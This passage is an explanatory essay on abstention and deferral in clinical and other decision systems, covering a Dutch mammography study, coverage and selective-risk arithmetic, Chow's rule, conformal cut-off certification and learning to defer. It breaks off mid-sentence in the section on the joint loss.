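# Abstention as a safety mechanism: decision systems that hand uncertain cases to human experts

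## What it means for a decision system to abstain

An automated decision system takes in a case, such as an X-ray, an exam script or a job application, and returns an answer, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a place on a shortlist. Most such systems answer every case they receive, even those on which they do little better than chance. Abstention is a system's choice to give no decision or advice on a particular case. When a system abstains and a human expert then decides the case, the process is called deferral. Some writers on medical AI call deferral a "first-class safety mechanism", as Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues note in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025).

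The idea of abstaining comes from machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading a smudged letter as a statistical decision and looked for the design that makes the fewest errors at a given rate of rejected characters. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the best possible rule for rejecting. The National Bureau of Standards' 1961 survey, *Automatic Character Recognition*, already describes readers under development that showed each unrecognised character to an operator, who could enter the right one by hand.

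### One mammogram, step by step

Researchers at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands tested an abstaining system on old screening mammograms. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, gives the numbers for a few individual women. For one, aged 67, the model's score for the probability of malignancy was 40, below the cut-off for recall (calling a woman back for further tests). On that score alone, her mammogram would have been classed as normal. But the model also estimated how uncertain its prediction was, and her uncertainty score of 0.86 was high enough for the system to abstain. Under the researchers' scheme, her images would then have gone to two radiologists, the ordinary procedure in Dutch screening. Two radiologists had in fact read her images and recalled her, and she had an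 invasive cancer.

The malignancy score is not always a good guide to its own reliability because deep neural networks tend to be overconfident, according to Sarah Verboom, who led the study. A second number is therefore needed to measure uncertainty, even though a score of 40 may already seem to express doubt. Her team tried several measures and chose entropy, which is highest when a model gives two answers equal probability and approaches zero as the probability of one answer approaches 100%.

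Confidence is the system's own estimate of the probability that its output for a case is correct. The Dutch uncertainty number is an entropy and rises as confidence falls, so 0.86 means low confidence, but it does not mean a 14% probability of being correct. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of outputs that are correct. In a well-calibrated system, about 80% of the outputs given 80% confidence are correct. The threshold is the confidence level below which the system abstains. It is separate from the recall cut-off, which divides "normal" from "recall". Verboom's team set both values on one half of their data and tested them on the other half.

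A confidence threshold can work without calibration. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, observes that the confidence measure often only needs to rank cases accurately, with the most likely errors at the bottom. A clinic could then have the system abstain on the lowest-ranked tenth of cases without anyone knowing what a given number means. Calibration matters when somebody wants to read the number as a probability, for instance to set the threshold at 95% because they will accept at most one error in twenty.

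Coverage and selective risk describe the whole stream of cases, and no single woman has either. Coverage is the share of cases on which the system does not abstain, 38% in the Dutch test. Selective risk is the average error, or loss, on the cases the system does decide. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, write f(x) for the system's answer on case x, and let g(x) equal 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it abstains. Then

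coverage φ = E[g(X)]

selective risk R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / φ

where E is the average over all cases and ℓ is the loss from answering f(X) when the truth is Y. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system receives 1,000 mammograms, decides 380 of them and gets four wrong. Its coverage is 38% and its selective risk is 4/380, or about 1%. The other 620 drop out of the fraction altogether, however well or badly the radiologists do on them. The loss need not treat all errors alike, either: a screening programme might count a missed cancer as many times worse than a needless recall.

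Another woman in the Dutch data, aged 52, had a malignancy score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57. The system classified her case as certain and would have sent her home without a radiologist seeing the images, but she had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. Her missed cancer counts toward the system's selective risk. Abstention could have helped her only with a stricter threshold, which would also have handed over other cases.

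### Automatic routing and withheld advice

The Dutch scheme is an example of automatic routing, in which the system decides some cases alone and a person decides the rest. Jabbour and colleagues studied a different arrangement under much the same name. Their participants were clinicians treating hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of these. The model showed either a score for each condition or a message that it "defers to you". This is withheld advice, in which a person decides every case but the system advises on only some of them. Because a patient could have several conditions at once, the model could withhold its score for pneumonia and still show the other two, so abstention in this study applies to a question about a patient rather than to the patient as a whole.

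Researchers call both arrangements "deferral" or "selective prediction", but coverage and selective risk have different consequences in each. Under automatic routing, coverage is the share of cases that no person has to decide, and selective risk is the error rate of the system's decisions on those cases. Under withheld advice, the clinician still decides every case, however high the coverage. Selective risk is then the error rate of the advice, which the clinician may correct or may be misled by. Automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong, is therefore a central concern. It cannot affect the cases that a routing system decides alone, because no person reviews the output, but this also means that no one can catch the system's mistakes.

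So a finding about one arrangement may not hold for the other, which is easy to miss because much of the evidence comes from simulations. Researchers take old cases, collect independent decisions from people and from the model, and compute what the two would have achieved together. This approximates automatic routing fairly well, although a radiologist who sees only doubtful images all day may read them differently. For withheld advice, researchers must also assume that a clinician who learns that the system has abstained will decide as if there were no system. Jabbour and colleagues point out that these situations are different. When a tool that usually gives advice abstains, a clinician might take that as a sign that the case is hard, or that the model found nothing worth reporting. Jabbour's team tested the assumption in an experiment with 259 clinicians.

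A system may also abstain for reasons other than uncertainty. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, designed a system that gives advice only when the advice is likely to help the person deciding. Such a system could withhold a high-confidence answer because the person would probably get the case right anyway.

### Neighbouring arrangements

Several other practices add a person or a second review to a machine's decisions but are not abstention. In *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues use the term "human oversight" for systems in which the machine answers every case and a person accepts or overrules each answer. Coverage is 100%, and the person's involvement does not depend on the machine's confidence. An appeal happens after a decision, when the person affected contests it. A rejected job applicant gets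 a human review because she appealed, while an equally doubtful rejection stands if nobody contests it.

A system can also pass a hard case to another model. Ruggieri and Pugnana give the example of an energy-saving model that handles most cases and leaves the difficult ones to a model that uses more energy. One could say the first model abstains, but the combined system still answers every case without handing any to a human expert.

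Asking for more data is a borderline case of abstention. A doctor with contradictory test results may hold off on a diagnosis and order another test, and a system could do the same, in which case the request follows from abstaining. Unlike deferral, this may return the case to the same decider with better evidence. In a technique called active learning, an algorithm also turns to an expert, picking examples for the expert to label. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that active learning is meant to make training more efficient, whereas abstention is meant to avoid an error on a case in actual use.

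Refusing a harmful request differs from abstaining. A chatbot that declines to explain how to make a poison may be able to explain it correctly, but it refuses because of the harm the answer could do. The same chatbot abstains when it replies that it does not know who won an obscure chess tournament in 1931.

### Ambiguity and novelty

A case can be risky to answer because it is ambiguous, meaning that it lies near the boundary between answers. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024), a philosophical study of these systems, illustrates this with tumours plotted by two measurements of their cells. Malignant and benign tumours form two overlapping clusters, and a new tumour that falls in the overlap resembles both. More training data of the same kind may not help, because the two measurements may leave out what distinguishes the tumours, or the model may be too simple, drawing a straight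 boundary where the true one curves.

The other reason to abstain is novelty, when a case is unlike the training data. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a healthcare system that gives no prediction for patients younger than those in its training data. Schuster gives the example of a dog-breed classifier, which has no right answer available when it is shown a cat. It does have one for a dog in the snow, but may well miss it if all its training pictures were taken in summer. Broken sensors and images doctored to fool the system also produce novel cases.

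The difference matters because a method that detects novel cases does not necessarily detect ambiguous ones, and vice versa. A system can recognise a novel case from the measurements of its training examples alone, but to recognise an ambiguous case it also needs their labels and usually the trained model. Hendrickx and colleagues note that the most common kinds of classifier learn where the boundary between answers lies but not which regions the training data filled, so a cat could be far from every boundary and be classified as a Husky with high confidence. An entropy measure like the one in the Dutch study detects when a model gives two answers similar probabilities, but by itself it does not test whether a mammogram resembles those in the training data. Saying that a system "abstains when it is unsure" therefore does not fully specify which cases it will catch.

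### Cases at the edge of the definition

A system can abstain because an image is too poor to read, such as a mammogram blurred by movement. Punzi and colleagues list poor imaging among the grounds on which a system for skin lesions might reject a picture, and Schuster describes developers who label blurred pictures "abstention" by hand so that the model learns to give that output. Both fit the definition, since the system gives no answer because of something about the case. Deferral is more doubtful, because a radiologist may not be able to read the blurred mammogram either, and the woman needs a new one. A program that crashes on a corrupt file also gives no answer, but this is not abstention, because the answer was not withheld by decision. If it were, every breakdown would count as a safety feature.

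A system that refers a case to a person because it is confident the case is suspicious has not abstained. In the Dutch scheme, a high malignancy score with low uncertainty leads straight to recall. Verboom suggested that it might be more acceptable for radiologists to review those cases as well as the uncertain ones. Radiologists would then receive both cases on which the model gave no answer and cases on which it gave a definite answer for them to check. Merging the two groups would make coverage look lower than it is, and would mix images the radiologist reads without a verdict from the model with images the model has already marked as suspicious.

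The hardest case is a system that gives a wide range instead of an answer. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, returns a set of answers built to contain the true one with a chosen probability. If the set for a tumour contains both "malignant" and "benign", the system has effectively abstained. But a set containing two of four possible breeds still rules out the other two. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) links the method to "partial rejection", which seems the right description. Whether a range counts as abstention depends on the decision someone has to make. An exam mark of "between 55 and 80" is enough to decide whether a student reached the pass mark of 50, but not whether she gets a prize awarded to everyone above 70.

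### Abstaining and suspending judgement

In philosophy, a person suspends judgement on a question when she takes a neutral stance towards it, neither believing nor disbelieving the possible answers. Schuster asks whether abstaining machines do anything comparable, and begins with the reasons for suspending. Sometimes a person suspends because nothing favours one answer over the others. Schuster matches this to ambiguity, where some features of a picture point to a Husky and others to a retriever. At other times there is a positive reason to suspend, and Schuster matches this to novelty, where the strangeness of the case is itself a reason to abstain. The pairing does not quite hold, because some ambiguous cases also give a positive reason. One of Schuster's own examples of such a reason is a fair lottery, where a person suspends because the outcome depends on chance. In some ambiguous cases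 the measurements likewise leave the outcome open, and the model has learned that they do.

Schuster mainly distinguishes systems by how developers build abstention in. In an attached system, they add it to a finished predictor. The added part may filter out strange cases before the predictor runs, or it may block answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. In Schuster's view, this does not amount to suspending judgement, because the predictor has answered whether the woman has cancer and the abstention concerns a different question, whether that answer is certain enough. The Dutch system fits this description. It had already given the 67-year-old's mammogram a score of 40, and so an answer of "normal", before anything stopped it from acting on that answer.

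In a merged system, abstention is an output the model learns to give. Developers can teach it with examples labelled "abstention", as with the blurred pictures. They can also leave the labels alone and change the training penalties to 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and something in between, say 0.2, for abstaining, whatever the truth is. The model then learns to abstain when answering would bring a higher penalty on average. Schuster accepts both methods as counterparts of suspension. The first resembles the view that a question has no determinate answer, and the second resembles the view that it has an answer which the present evidence does not reveal.

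Schuster prefers merged systems, partly because they can give better explanations. In an experiment that Schuster describes, Thulasidasan and colleagues smudged a tenth of their training images and scrambled the labels on those images. Although no image was labeled "abstention", the model learned to abstain on smudged images, and a heat map showed that the smudge had driven its output. By contrast, an attached system with a threshold can report only that its confidence was too low.

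This preference matters less to someone whose concern is wrong decisions, because two systems that hand over the same cases are equally safe, however each comes to abstain. A threshold also has a practical advantage, since a hospital can add it to a model it already owns and adjust it later without retraining. The construction does matter when advice is withheld. A model with an attached abstention has already produced an answer that the clinician cannot see, and she may try to guess it. To guard against this, Jabbour and colleagues required clinicians in the abstention group to tick a box before continuing, confirming that the model's abstention might or might not conceal a positive finding.

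## The argument that handing over uncertain cases is safer

The usual argument for deferral is that a system is most often wrong when it is least sure, so a person should decide those cases. The full argument needs four premises.

1. The system's errors are concentrated in cases it can identify.
2. A person decides those cases better than the system would, with the time and skill available.
3. Receiving a case from the system does not worsen the person's judgement.
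4. The resulting division of cases is fair to the people affected.

If all four hold, the conclusion is that the combined system, machine plus person, does less harm than the machine alone.

The first three premises concern how many errors occur, and the fourth concerns who bears them. A hospital could cut its total errors and still leave patients with a rare disease worse off if the system confidently misread their scans instead of handing them to an expert. In its review of earlier work, *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper about confidence in models that read medical images and text, warns that abstention can harm patients with under-represented conditions even when calibration looks good on average.

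### A thousand cases

Suppose a hospital's system decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. If it instead hands 200 of them to human experts, and those 200 contain 60 of the errors, the system still makes 40 errors on the other 800. If the experts get 20% of their 200 cases wrong, they make 40 errors, and the total falls from 100 to 80. If they get 30% wrong, they make 60 errors, as many as the system would have made, and the hospital has paid for 200 human decisions without reducing the total number of errors. At 35% they make 70 errors, and the total rises to 110.

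The 40 errors on the other 800 cases occur with or without deferral, so they cancel out of the comparison. What remains is a break-even condition: human error on the handed-over cases must be below the system's error on those same cases. Write m for the system's error rate on the handed-over cases and h for the human rate. With coverage φ and selective risk R, counting every error equally,

error of the system alone = φR + (1 − φ)m

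error of the combined system = φR + (1 − φ)h

reduction in error = (1 − φ)(m − h)

In the example, the reduction is 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.02, or 20 errors per thousand cases.

Overall error rates can make handing over cases look worse or better than it is. The system errs on only 10% of all its cases, so people who err on 20% of the 200 uncertain ones look twice as bad, but handing those cases to them still helps because the system errs on them even more often. A radiologist who errs on 5% of an ordinary day's images may do much worse on the images left after a machine has taken the easy ones. A fair comparison requires measuring both error rates on the same 200 cases.

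The condition also shows how the first three premises depend on one another. The first determines how accurate the people need to be. If the system had picked its 200 cases at random, they would have contained about 20 errors, the break-even rate would have been 10%, and people erring on 20% would have raised the total to 120 errors. The second and third premises together determine h. People who err on 20% of such cases in their normal work might err on 32% when they are rushed or misled by the system's abstention, and the total would then be 104.

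So the more accurate of two systems can be the worse one to combine with people. Suppose a rival system gets 120 cases wrong, but 100 of those errors fall among the 200 cases it hands over. The other 20 errors remain, and people who err on 20% of the 200 cases add 40, for a total of 60. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (2026) presents a method for marking out a "Gray Zone" of judgements that need human review. The researchers found a similar pattern when they applied it to two cancer-screening algorithms cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Mass General Research Institute's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* reports that, under the strictest safety requirements, the algorithm with the better performance metrics was the less safe of the two.

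A system that abstains on low confidence alone doesn't account for h, because it has no information about how well the person would do. Learning to defer accounts for h by training the system to hand over a case when the human is expected to do better on it. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces this approach to Madras and colleagues in 2018 and to Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, and distinguishes it from plain abstention by its explicit modelling of the expert's performance.

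### Three other comparisons

The argument compares the combined system with full automation, but hardly any hospital is choosing between those two. Most hospitals today have people decide every case, and some give those people a machine's advice. The same deferral scheme can be better or worse than either of these alternatives.

We can see how by adding some invented figures to the example. People working alone err on 20% of the 200 hard cases and 8% of the other 800. When they always see the system's advice, their error rate falls to 4% on the 800, where 5% of the advice is wrong, but rises to 26% on the 200, where 30% is wrong. In the last row, they see advice only on the 800.

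| Arrangement | Errors on the 800 | Errors on the 200 | Total errors | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 64 | 40 | 104 | 1,000 |
| System alone | 40 | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| People who always see advice | 32 | 52 | 84 | 1,000 |
| Automatic routing | 40 | 40 | 80 | 200 |
| Withheld advice | 32 | 40 | 72 | 1,000 |

Automatic routing makes fewer errors than full automation because people do better on the 200 cases it hands over, and fewer than people alone because the system errs less often than they do on the 800 it keeps. If people working alone erred on just 3% of those 800, they would make 64 errors in all, and a hospital that moved from human decisions to routing would see its errors rise to 80. So a study showing that routing is safer than full automation doesn't give a hospital with doctors this accurate a safety reason to adopt it. The hospital might still adopt routing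 to spare its doctors the 800 decisions.

Withheld advice does best in the table only under two assumptions. The first is that people decide the 200 cases as well as they would without a system. Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians missed more needed treatments when the system told them it was abstaining than when they worked without it. The second is that withholding advice on some cases doesn't change how people use it on the rest. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with personal finance decisions, withholding advice at random so that the quality of the remaining advice stayed the same. People who considered themselves expert accepted more of the advice they got, and people who did not tended to accept less. Either shift would change the 32 errors in the last row, and whether errors rose or fell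 would depend on who the users were and whether the advice was good.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Deferral can reduce the number of errors and still increase the harm they do, because some errors are worse than others. Suppose the 1,000 cases are screening images, and the system's 60 errors on the handed-over cases are 20 missed cancers and 40 false alarms. People make only 40 errors on those images, but 30 are missed cancers and 10 are false alarms. Deferral therefore prevents 20 errors. But if a missed cancer does five times the harm of a false alarm, the system's errors add up to 20 × 5 + 40 = 140 and the people's to 30 × 5 + 10 = 160, so deferral increases the harm. In this example, deferral reduces harm only if a missed cancer is less than three times as bad as a false alarm.

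The break-even condition still holds if expected harm replaces error rate on both sides, but someone then has to judge how bad each kind of error is, and the answer differs between a cancer clinic and an exam board. This is partly why Jabbour and colleagues object to deferral as a default. They argue that in acute respiratory failure, leaving a patient untreated may do more harm than treating one who did not need it, so a scheme that produces fewer false alarms but more misses could leave patients worse off even if it improves accuracy.

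Handing over cases also creates work and delay. In the original example, people make 200 decisions to prevent 20 errors, or ten for each error prevented, and patients wait while they do it. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), which tests language models on synthetic clinical cases with missing information, notes that inappropriate deferral could delay care or add to clinicians' workload. It scores a deferral as a non-decision and gives it no credit as a correct action, because there is no clinically validated standard for when deferring is appropriate. This approach seems right to adopt more widely, because if every deferral were rewarded, a system could get the highest score by never deciding anything.

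### Why people recommend deferral

The phrase "first-class safety mechanism" comes from Tej Azad, Harlan Krumholz and Suchi Saria, whose 2026 article in *Nature Medicine* sets out principles for judging whether clinical AI is ready for use. Jabbour and colleagues connect it with the argument, drawn from an article by Laura Zwaan and colleagues in *NEJM AI*, that deferral lets clinicians keep their autonomy when the AI is wrong or uncertain. This is true when the AI is uncertain, but not when it is wrong and confident, because it will not defer those cases. The 40 errors on the 800 cases in the example are of this kind.

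Another reason is that a system does less damage by admitting it doesn't know than by guessing confidently. KevinMD's *why the safest medical ai knows when not to answer* (2026), an opinion piece, praises UpToDate Expert AI, a tool that answers doctors' clinical questions, for reportedly declining 19% of real questions, far more than general-purpose models did. Shryock's *AI's new prescription* (2026) reports that MIT researchers make a similar case for "humble" AI. They propose an add-on for existing clinical models that detects when a prediction is more certain than the evidence supports, then prompts a specific test or a specialist consultation. This proposal is more specific than a high refusal rate because it includes what should happen next. The 19% figure alone doesn't show whether the tool declined questions it would have got wrong or many it would have got right. *READY or Not* (2026),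 a paper on AI agents in business, points out that a deferral rate doesn't show what happens to the deferred cases, so its method evaluates the human review along with the machine.

Much of the support for deferral comes from its potential to save scarce expert time. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) recommends it to reduce the number of cases experts must review while keeping more oversight than autonomous AI would allow, and adds that some patients could get a decision sooner. Almost any deferral scheme requires less expert review than having people check every case and keeps more oversight than full automation, but neither comparison shows that errors fall. The paper also proposes a third option besides deciding and deferring, in which the system passes the case to a person along with its own guidance when that guidance is likely to help.

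*When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* (2025), an ethics paper, proposes that hospitals cut back human review only after a period of reviewing every case. Its example is an imagined chatbot, Consent-GPT, that talks patients through consent to surgery. At first the treating surgeon would review every patient's consent. Later it may be appropriate to review only the conversations that the chatbot, a reviewing clinician or the patient has flagged as challenging. This relies less on the first premise than most proposals do, because a confused patient can ask for a person even if the chatbot has not flagged the conversation. The initial period could also provide the numbers needed to check the break-even condition, if the hospital recorded how often the chatbot and the surgeon were each wrong on the conversations the chatbot flagged.

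Technical researchers tend to attach conditions to their support. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) calls deferral a promising way to ensure clinical safety, provided it still works when the images differ from those used in training. *Act or Defer*, from a Harvard laboratory, notes that a model with strong average accuracy can still make most of its errors among the patients it selects for action. Its method lets a clinic limit the expected share of false positives among those patients, and defers the others. That limit is a real safety property, but it covers one kind of error in the cases the model keeps, and the outcomes of deferred patients still depend on whoever sees them next.

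### Objections to making it the default

Jabbour and colleagues object to treating deferral as safe until shown otherwise, not to deferral itself. They want each hospital or other user to test its effects in the setting where it will be used, with attention to which errors that setting can tolerate. The arithmetic above supports their position, because the sign of m − h depends on the particular doctors, cases and machines and can't be derived from a general principle.

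*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) raises a broader objection, that doctors already working at the limits of their time and attention cannot be relied on to catch a machine's mistakes. Its example is a thyroid nodule that the doctor judges benign and the AI flags as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could mean needless treatment, while overriding it means paperwork, and possible liability if the machine was right. This objection is about doctors who review a machine's answers, and only part of it applies to deferral. A doctor who receives a case without a verdict has nothing to override, and a system that hands over only a fifth of the cases leaves more time for each. But the objection about time returns if the hospital responds by employing fewer doctors, because the second premise concerns the time actually available.

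Other critics doubt that people make better decisions than machines. In August 2026 the investor Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel and others published an article on this in *JAMA*. According to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, they argued that AI already outperforms physicians at diagnosis, prescribing and managing chronic disease, and that keeping humans in the loop may ultimately make care worse. If they are right about the hard cases as well as the easy ones, h is above m and every deferral does harm.

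Some trials support their view. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians in which diagnostic reasoning scores were 74% for physicians alone, 76% for physicians with AI and 92% for AI alone. In a 2025 trial of treatment decisions with 92 physicians, the corresponding scores were 35.7%, 43.0% and 43.7%. Both trials used GPT-4, which is several generations old, so the gap may have widened since. They also used only a few tidy written cases, six in the first trial and five in the second. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, says in UCSF's *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that much of the wider evidence also comes from simulated patients and measures steps in care, such as choosing a test, instead of how patients fare. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics where an AI system improved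 the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure.

These trials also report scores only across all cases, so they don't show whether doctors do better than the machine on the cases it would hand over. Using real patients would not fix this. A machine can make fewer errors than doctors overall but more on the cases it is least sure of. In the table above, one machine makes 100 errors overall to the doctors' 104, but 60 to their 40 on the cases it would hand over.

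## How a system chooses which cases to hand over

Whether deferral meets the break-even condition depends a lot on which cases the system hands over. The oldest method for choosing them, Chow's rule, comes from the work on reading printed characters and is based only on the system's expected performance. It sets a penalty for abstaining and compares it with the expected loss from answering.

### Chow's rule

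Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs c whatever the truth is. For each case the system has a probability for every possible answer. Its best answer is the one with the highest probability, p, and that answer is wrong with probability 1 − p. Answering therefore costs 1 − p on average, and the system should

abstain when 1 − p > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c.

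With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. If a tumour is malignant with probability 0.88, the system answers, because the expected cost of 0.12 is below 0.2. If the probability is 0.65, answering has an expected cost of 0.35, so the system abstains. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that the rule does not require exact probabilities. The system answers whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. With two possible answers, c also has to be below 0.5, because guessing at random has an expected cost of only 0.5 and abstaining should not cost more than that.

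The same reasoning applies when some errors are worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) uses r(x) for the expected loss from the best answer on case x, and the system abstains when r(x) > c, where c is the loss from abstaining. Suppose the loss is 5 for a missed cancer, 1 for a needless recall and 0.4 for abstaining. If the probability of cancer is q, the expected loss is 5q for answering "normal" and 1 − q for answering "recall". Both exceed 0.4 when q is between 0.08 and 0.6, so the system hands over those mammograms. It sends a mammogram with a 10% chance of cancer to a radiologist, even though it is 90% sure the mammogram is normal, but it recalls a patient with a 65% chance without asking the radiologist. A confidence threshold alone could not produce this result, because any threshold high enough to hand over the first mammogram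 would also hand over the second.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. An overconfident system might assign a probability of 0.85 to answers that are right 70% of the time. It would then give those answers at an expected loss of 0.3, when abstaining would have meant a loss of 0.2. Setting c, the loss for abstaining, is harder. Franc and colleagues point out that errors and abstentions can be measured in different units, such as missed cancers and radiologists' hours. c must also account for everything that happens after the system abstains, including the person's mistakes. A fixed c assigns the same loss to every handed-over case, however hard the person will find it.

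### When staff time is fixed

A hospital may not know what an abstention costs, but it usually knows how many images its radiologists can read in a day. It can then set a minimum coverage, ω, and look for the lowest selective risk at that coverage:

minimise R subject to φ ≥ ω

The solution is to answer the cases in increasing order of estimated risk, r(x), until the share answered reaches ω. The cut-off is therefore a quantile of estimated risk. Suppose 1,000 images arrive each day and the radiologists can read 200, so ω = 0.8. If 780 images have an estimated risk below 6% and another 50 have a risk of exactly 6%, the system answers the 780 and a random 20 of the 50.

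A hospital could instead fix the highest selective risk it will accept and ask for as much coverage as possible. The cut-off for a single case can then be well above the target, because low-risk cases bring down the average. Suppose 600 cases have a risk of 1%, 200 have a risk of 5% and 200 have a risk of 30%. With a target of 2%, the system can answer the first 600 and the 200 at 5%, because the expected number of errors is 6 + 10 = 16 in 800 answers, which is exactly 2%. Franc and colleagues prove that setting a penalty for abstention, fixing coverage and fixing selective risk all lead to the same kind of strategy, in which the system answers when r(x) is below a cut-off and abstains when it is above. The hospital's choice among the three changes only the cut-off.

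Images arrive one at a time, so a hospital has to set its cut-off from past cases rather than by ranking the whole day's images. If a faulty scanner makes many images hard to read, a fixed cut-off sends the radiologists more than the planned 200 images. The hospital could loosen the cut-off to keep the number at 200, but the system would then answer riskier cases.

All of this applies to classification, where each case gets its own answer, but not directly to ranking job applicants, where each applicant's rank depends on the other applicants.

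### Setting the cut-off on held-out cases

In practice, nobody knows r(x). Developers have a confidence score that ranks cases more or less well, and they need to find the error rate that each cut-off on that score would produce. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) gives a procedure for this, outlined below.

1. Finish training the model and settle on a confidence score.
2. Set aside a calibration set: cases with known answers that played no part in training and come from the population the system will serve.
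3. List the candidate cut-offs before looking at the answers in the calibration set.
4. For each cut-off, count the cases the system would answer and the errors it would make on them, and compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate.
5. Among the cut-offs whose bound is within the target, choose the one that answers the most cases. If there are none, the system has no certified cut-off and abstains on everything.

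Without the bound, a system might use whichever cut-off lets it answer the most cases while keeping the observed error rate within the target. The true error rate can still be above the target, because searching through many cut-offs tends to turn up one that looks good by luck. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) measured how often this happens in simulations with 200 calibration cases and a 5% target. When cut-offs were chosen without the bound, the true error rate exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. It never did when they were chosen with the bound, but at that target the system also answered almost no cases.

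The Clopper–Pearson bound does best in Zhou and Wang's tests. It is roughly the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced as few errors as were observed. Suppose the target error rate is 10%, the developers accept a 10% chance that the guarantee fails, and they search over 200 cut-offs. Each cut-off then gets a 200th of that chance, or 0.05%. If the true error rate were 10%, the probability of seeing no errors in 73 answers would be 0.9 to the power 73, or about 0.046%, so 73 error-free answers are enough to certify the target. A 5% target takes 149 error-free answers. A clinic with a few dozen labelled images cannot certify either target, however good its model is.

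Gogulapati tried the procedure on small photographs of everyday objects, with a classifier that erred on about 7% of them. With a 5% target and 1,000 calibration images, a cut-off on entropy let the system answer 85% of new images, and it got 2% of those wrong. The error rate was below 5% because guaranteeing the target requires a cautious cut-off. A looser one would have let the system answer more images, but without the guarantee. With 250 calibration images, the procedure could not certify the 5% target when it used a score based on how far an image lay from typical members of its class. These figures come from one dataset and one training run, so they illustrate the method but may not predict its results elsewhere.

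### What conformal guarantees promise and assume

The procedure belongs to a family of methods that grew out of conformal prediction. If α is the target and δ the accepted chance of failure, the promise is that

P(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over the random choice of calibration set. With δ = 0.1, if many hospitals each collected their own calibration set and followed the steps, at least 90% of them should end up with a cut-off whose true selective risk is within the target. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gave an early algorithm of this kind, which finds the cut-off by binary search. *Learn then Test* (2021) treats the choice as a series of statistical tests, one for each candidate cut-off.

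Some methods guarantee only that the chance of error on the next answered case is at most α, averaged over calibration sets as well as cases. Even this is hard to prove for abstention, because the usual conformal argument requires a loss that never rises as the cut-off gets stricter, and selective risk can rise. If a system answers 100 cases with five errors and a stricter cut-off removes ten correct answers, its error rate rises from 5% to 5.6%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) avoids this requirement by bounding how much any single case can affect the method's result. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines abstention with sets of answers, using one threshold to choose which cases to accept and another to set the size of the answer set for each.

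These guarantees hold even when the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated, though a weak model gets low coverage. They assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the future cases could trade places without changing any of the probabilities. A new scanner or a different mix of patients breaks this assumption. In another simulation, Zhou and Wang set the cut-offs using three groups of cases and then tested the system on three different groups. Certified cut-offs exceeded the target in 9% to 30% of trials, although δ allowed only 10%. When the researchers mixed all six groups into both sets, the same methods exceeded the target in at most 1% of trials.

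The guarantee is also an average over all answered cases. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns that a system can meet its target for the majority but miss it for a minority. The guarantee also covers only R, so a hospital could use a system that meets it and still make more errors in total than before.

### Two cases on which the rules disagree

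Every method so far ignores the person. To see what this can cost, take two kinds of case that turn up equally often.

| | System is right | Person is right |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | 70% | 60% |
| Case B | 85% | 95% |

A system with an 80% confidence threshold hands over A and keeps B. The person gets 60% of the A cases right and the system gets 85% of the B cases right, for an average of 72.5%, which is worse than the 77.5% either would have averaged alone. No threshold does better than that, because below 70% the system keeps everything and above 85% it hands over everything, and both give 77.5%.

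The system should keep A and hand over B, which gives 70% and 95%, or 82.5% on average. The system is less sure about A than about B, but the person is even less accurate on A. Learning to defer aims for this arrangement. If people were equally accurate on every case, the two rules would agree when the threshold was set at the person's accuracy. The rules choose different cases when people struggle with the same cases as the system, or are especially accurate where the system is already fairly confident. Finding out how often that happens requires tests on real readings, such as those of radiologists.

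### The joint loss

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put the 2018 method of Madras and colleagues on a firmer footing by writing down one loss for the system and the expert together. With f(x) for the system's answer, g(x) equal to 1 if it answers and 0 if it defers, M for the expert's decision and Y for the truth, the loss is

L(f, g) = E[ g(X) · 1{f(X) ≠ Y} + (1 − g(X)) · 1{M ≠ Y} ]

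where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. This is simply the error rate of the combined system, and the way to minimise it is to pick the smaller expected error on each case:

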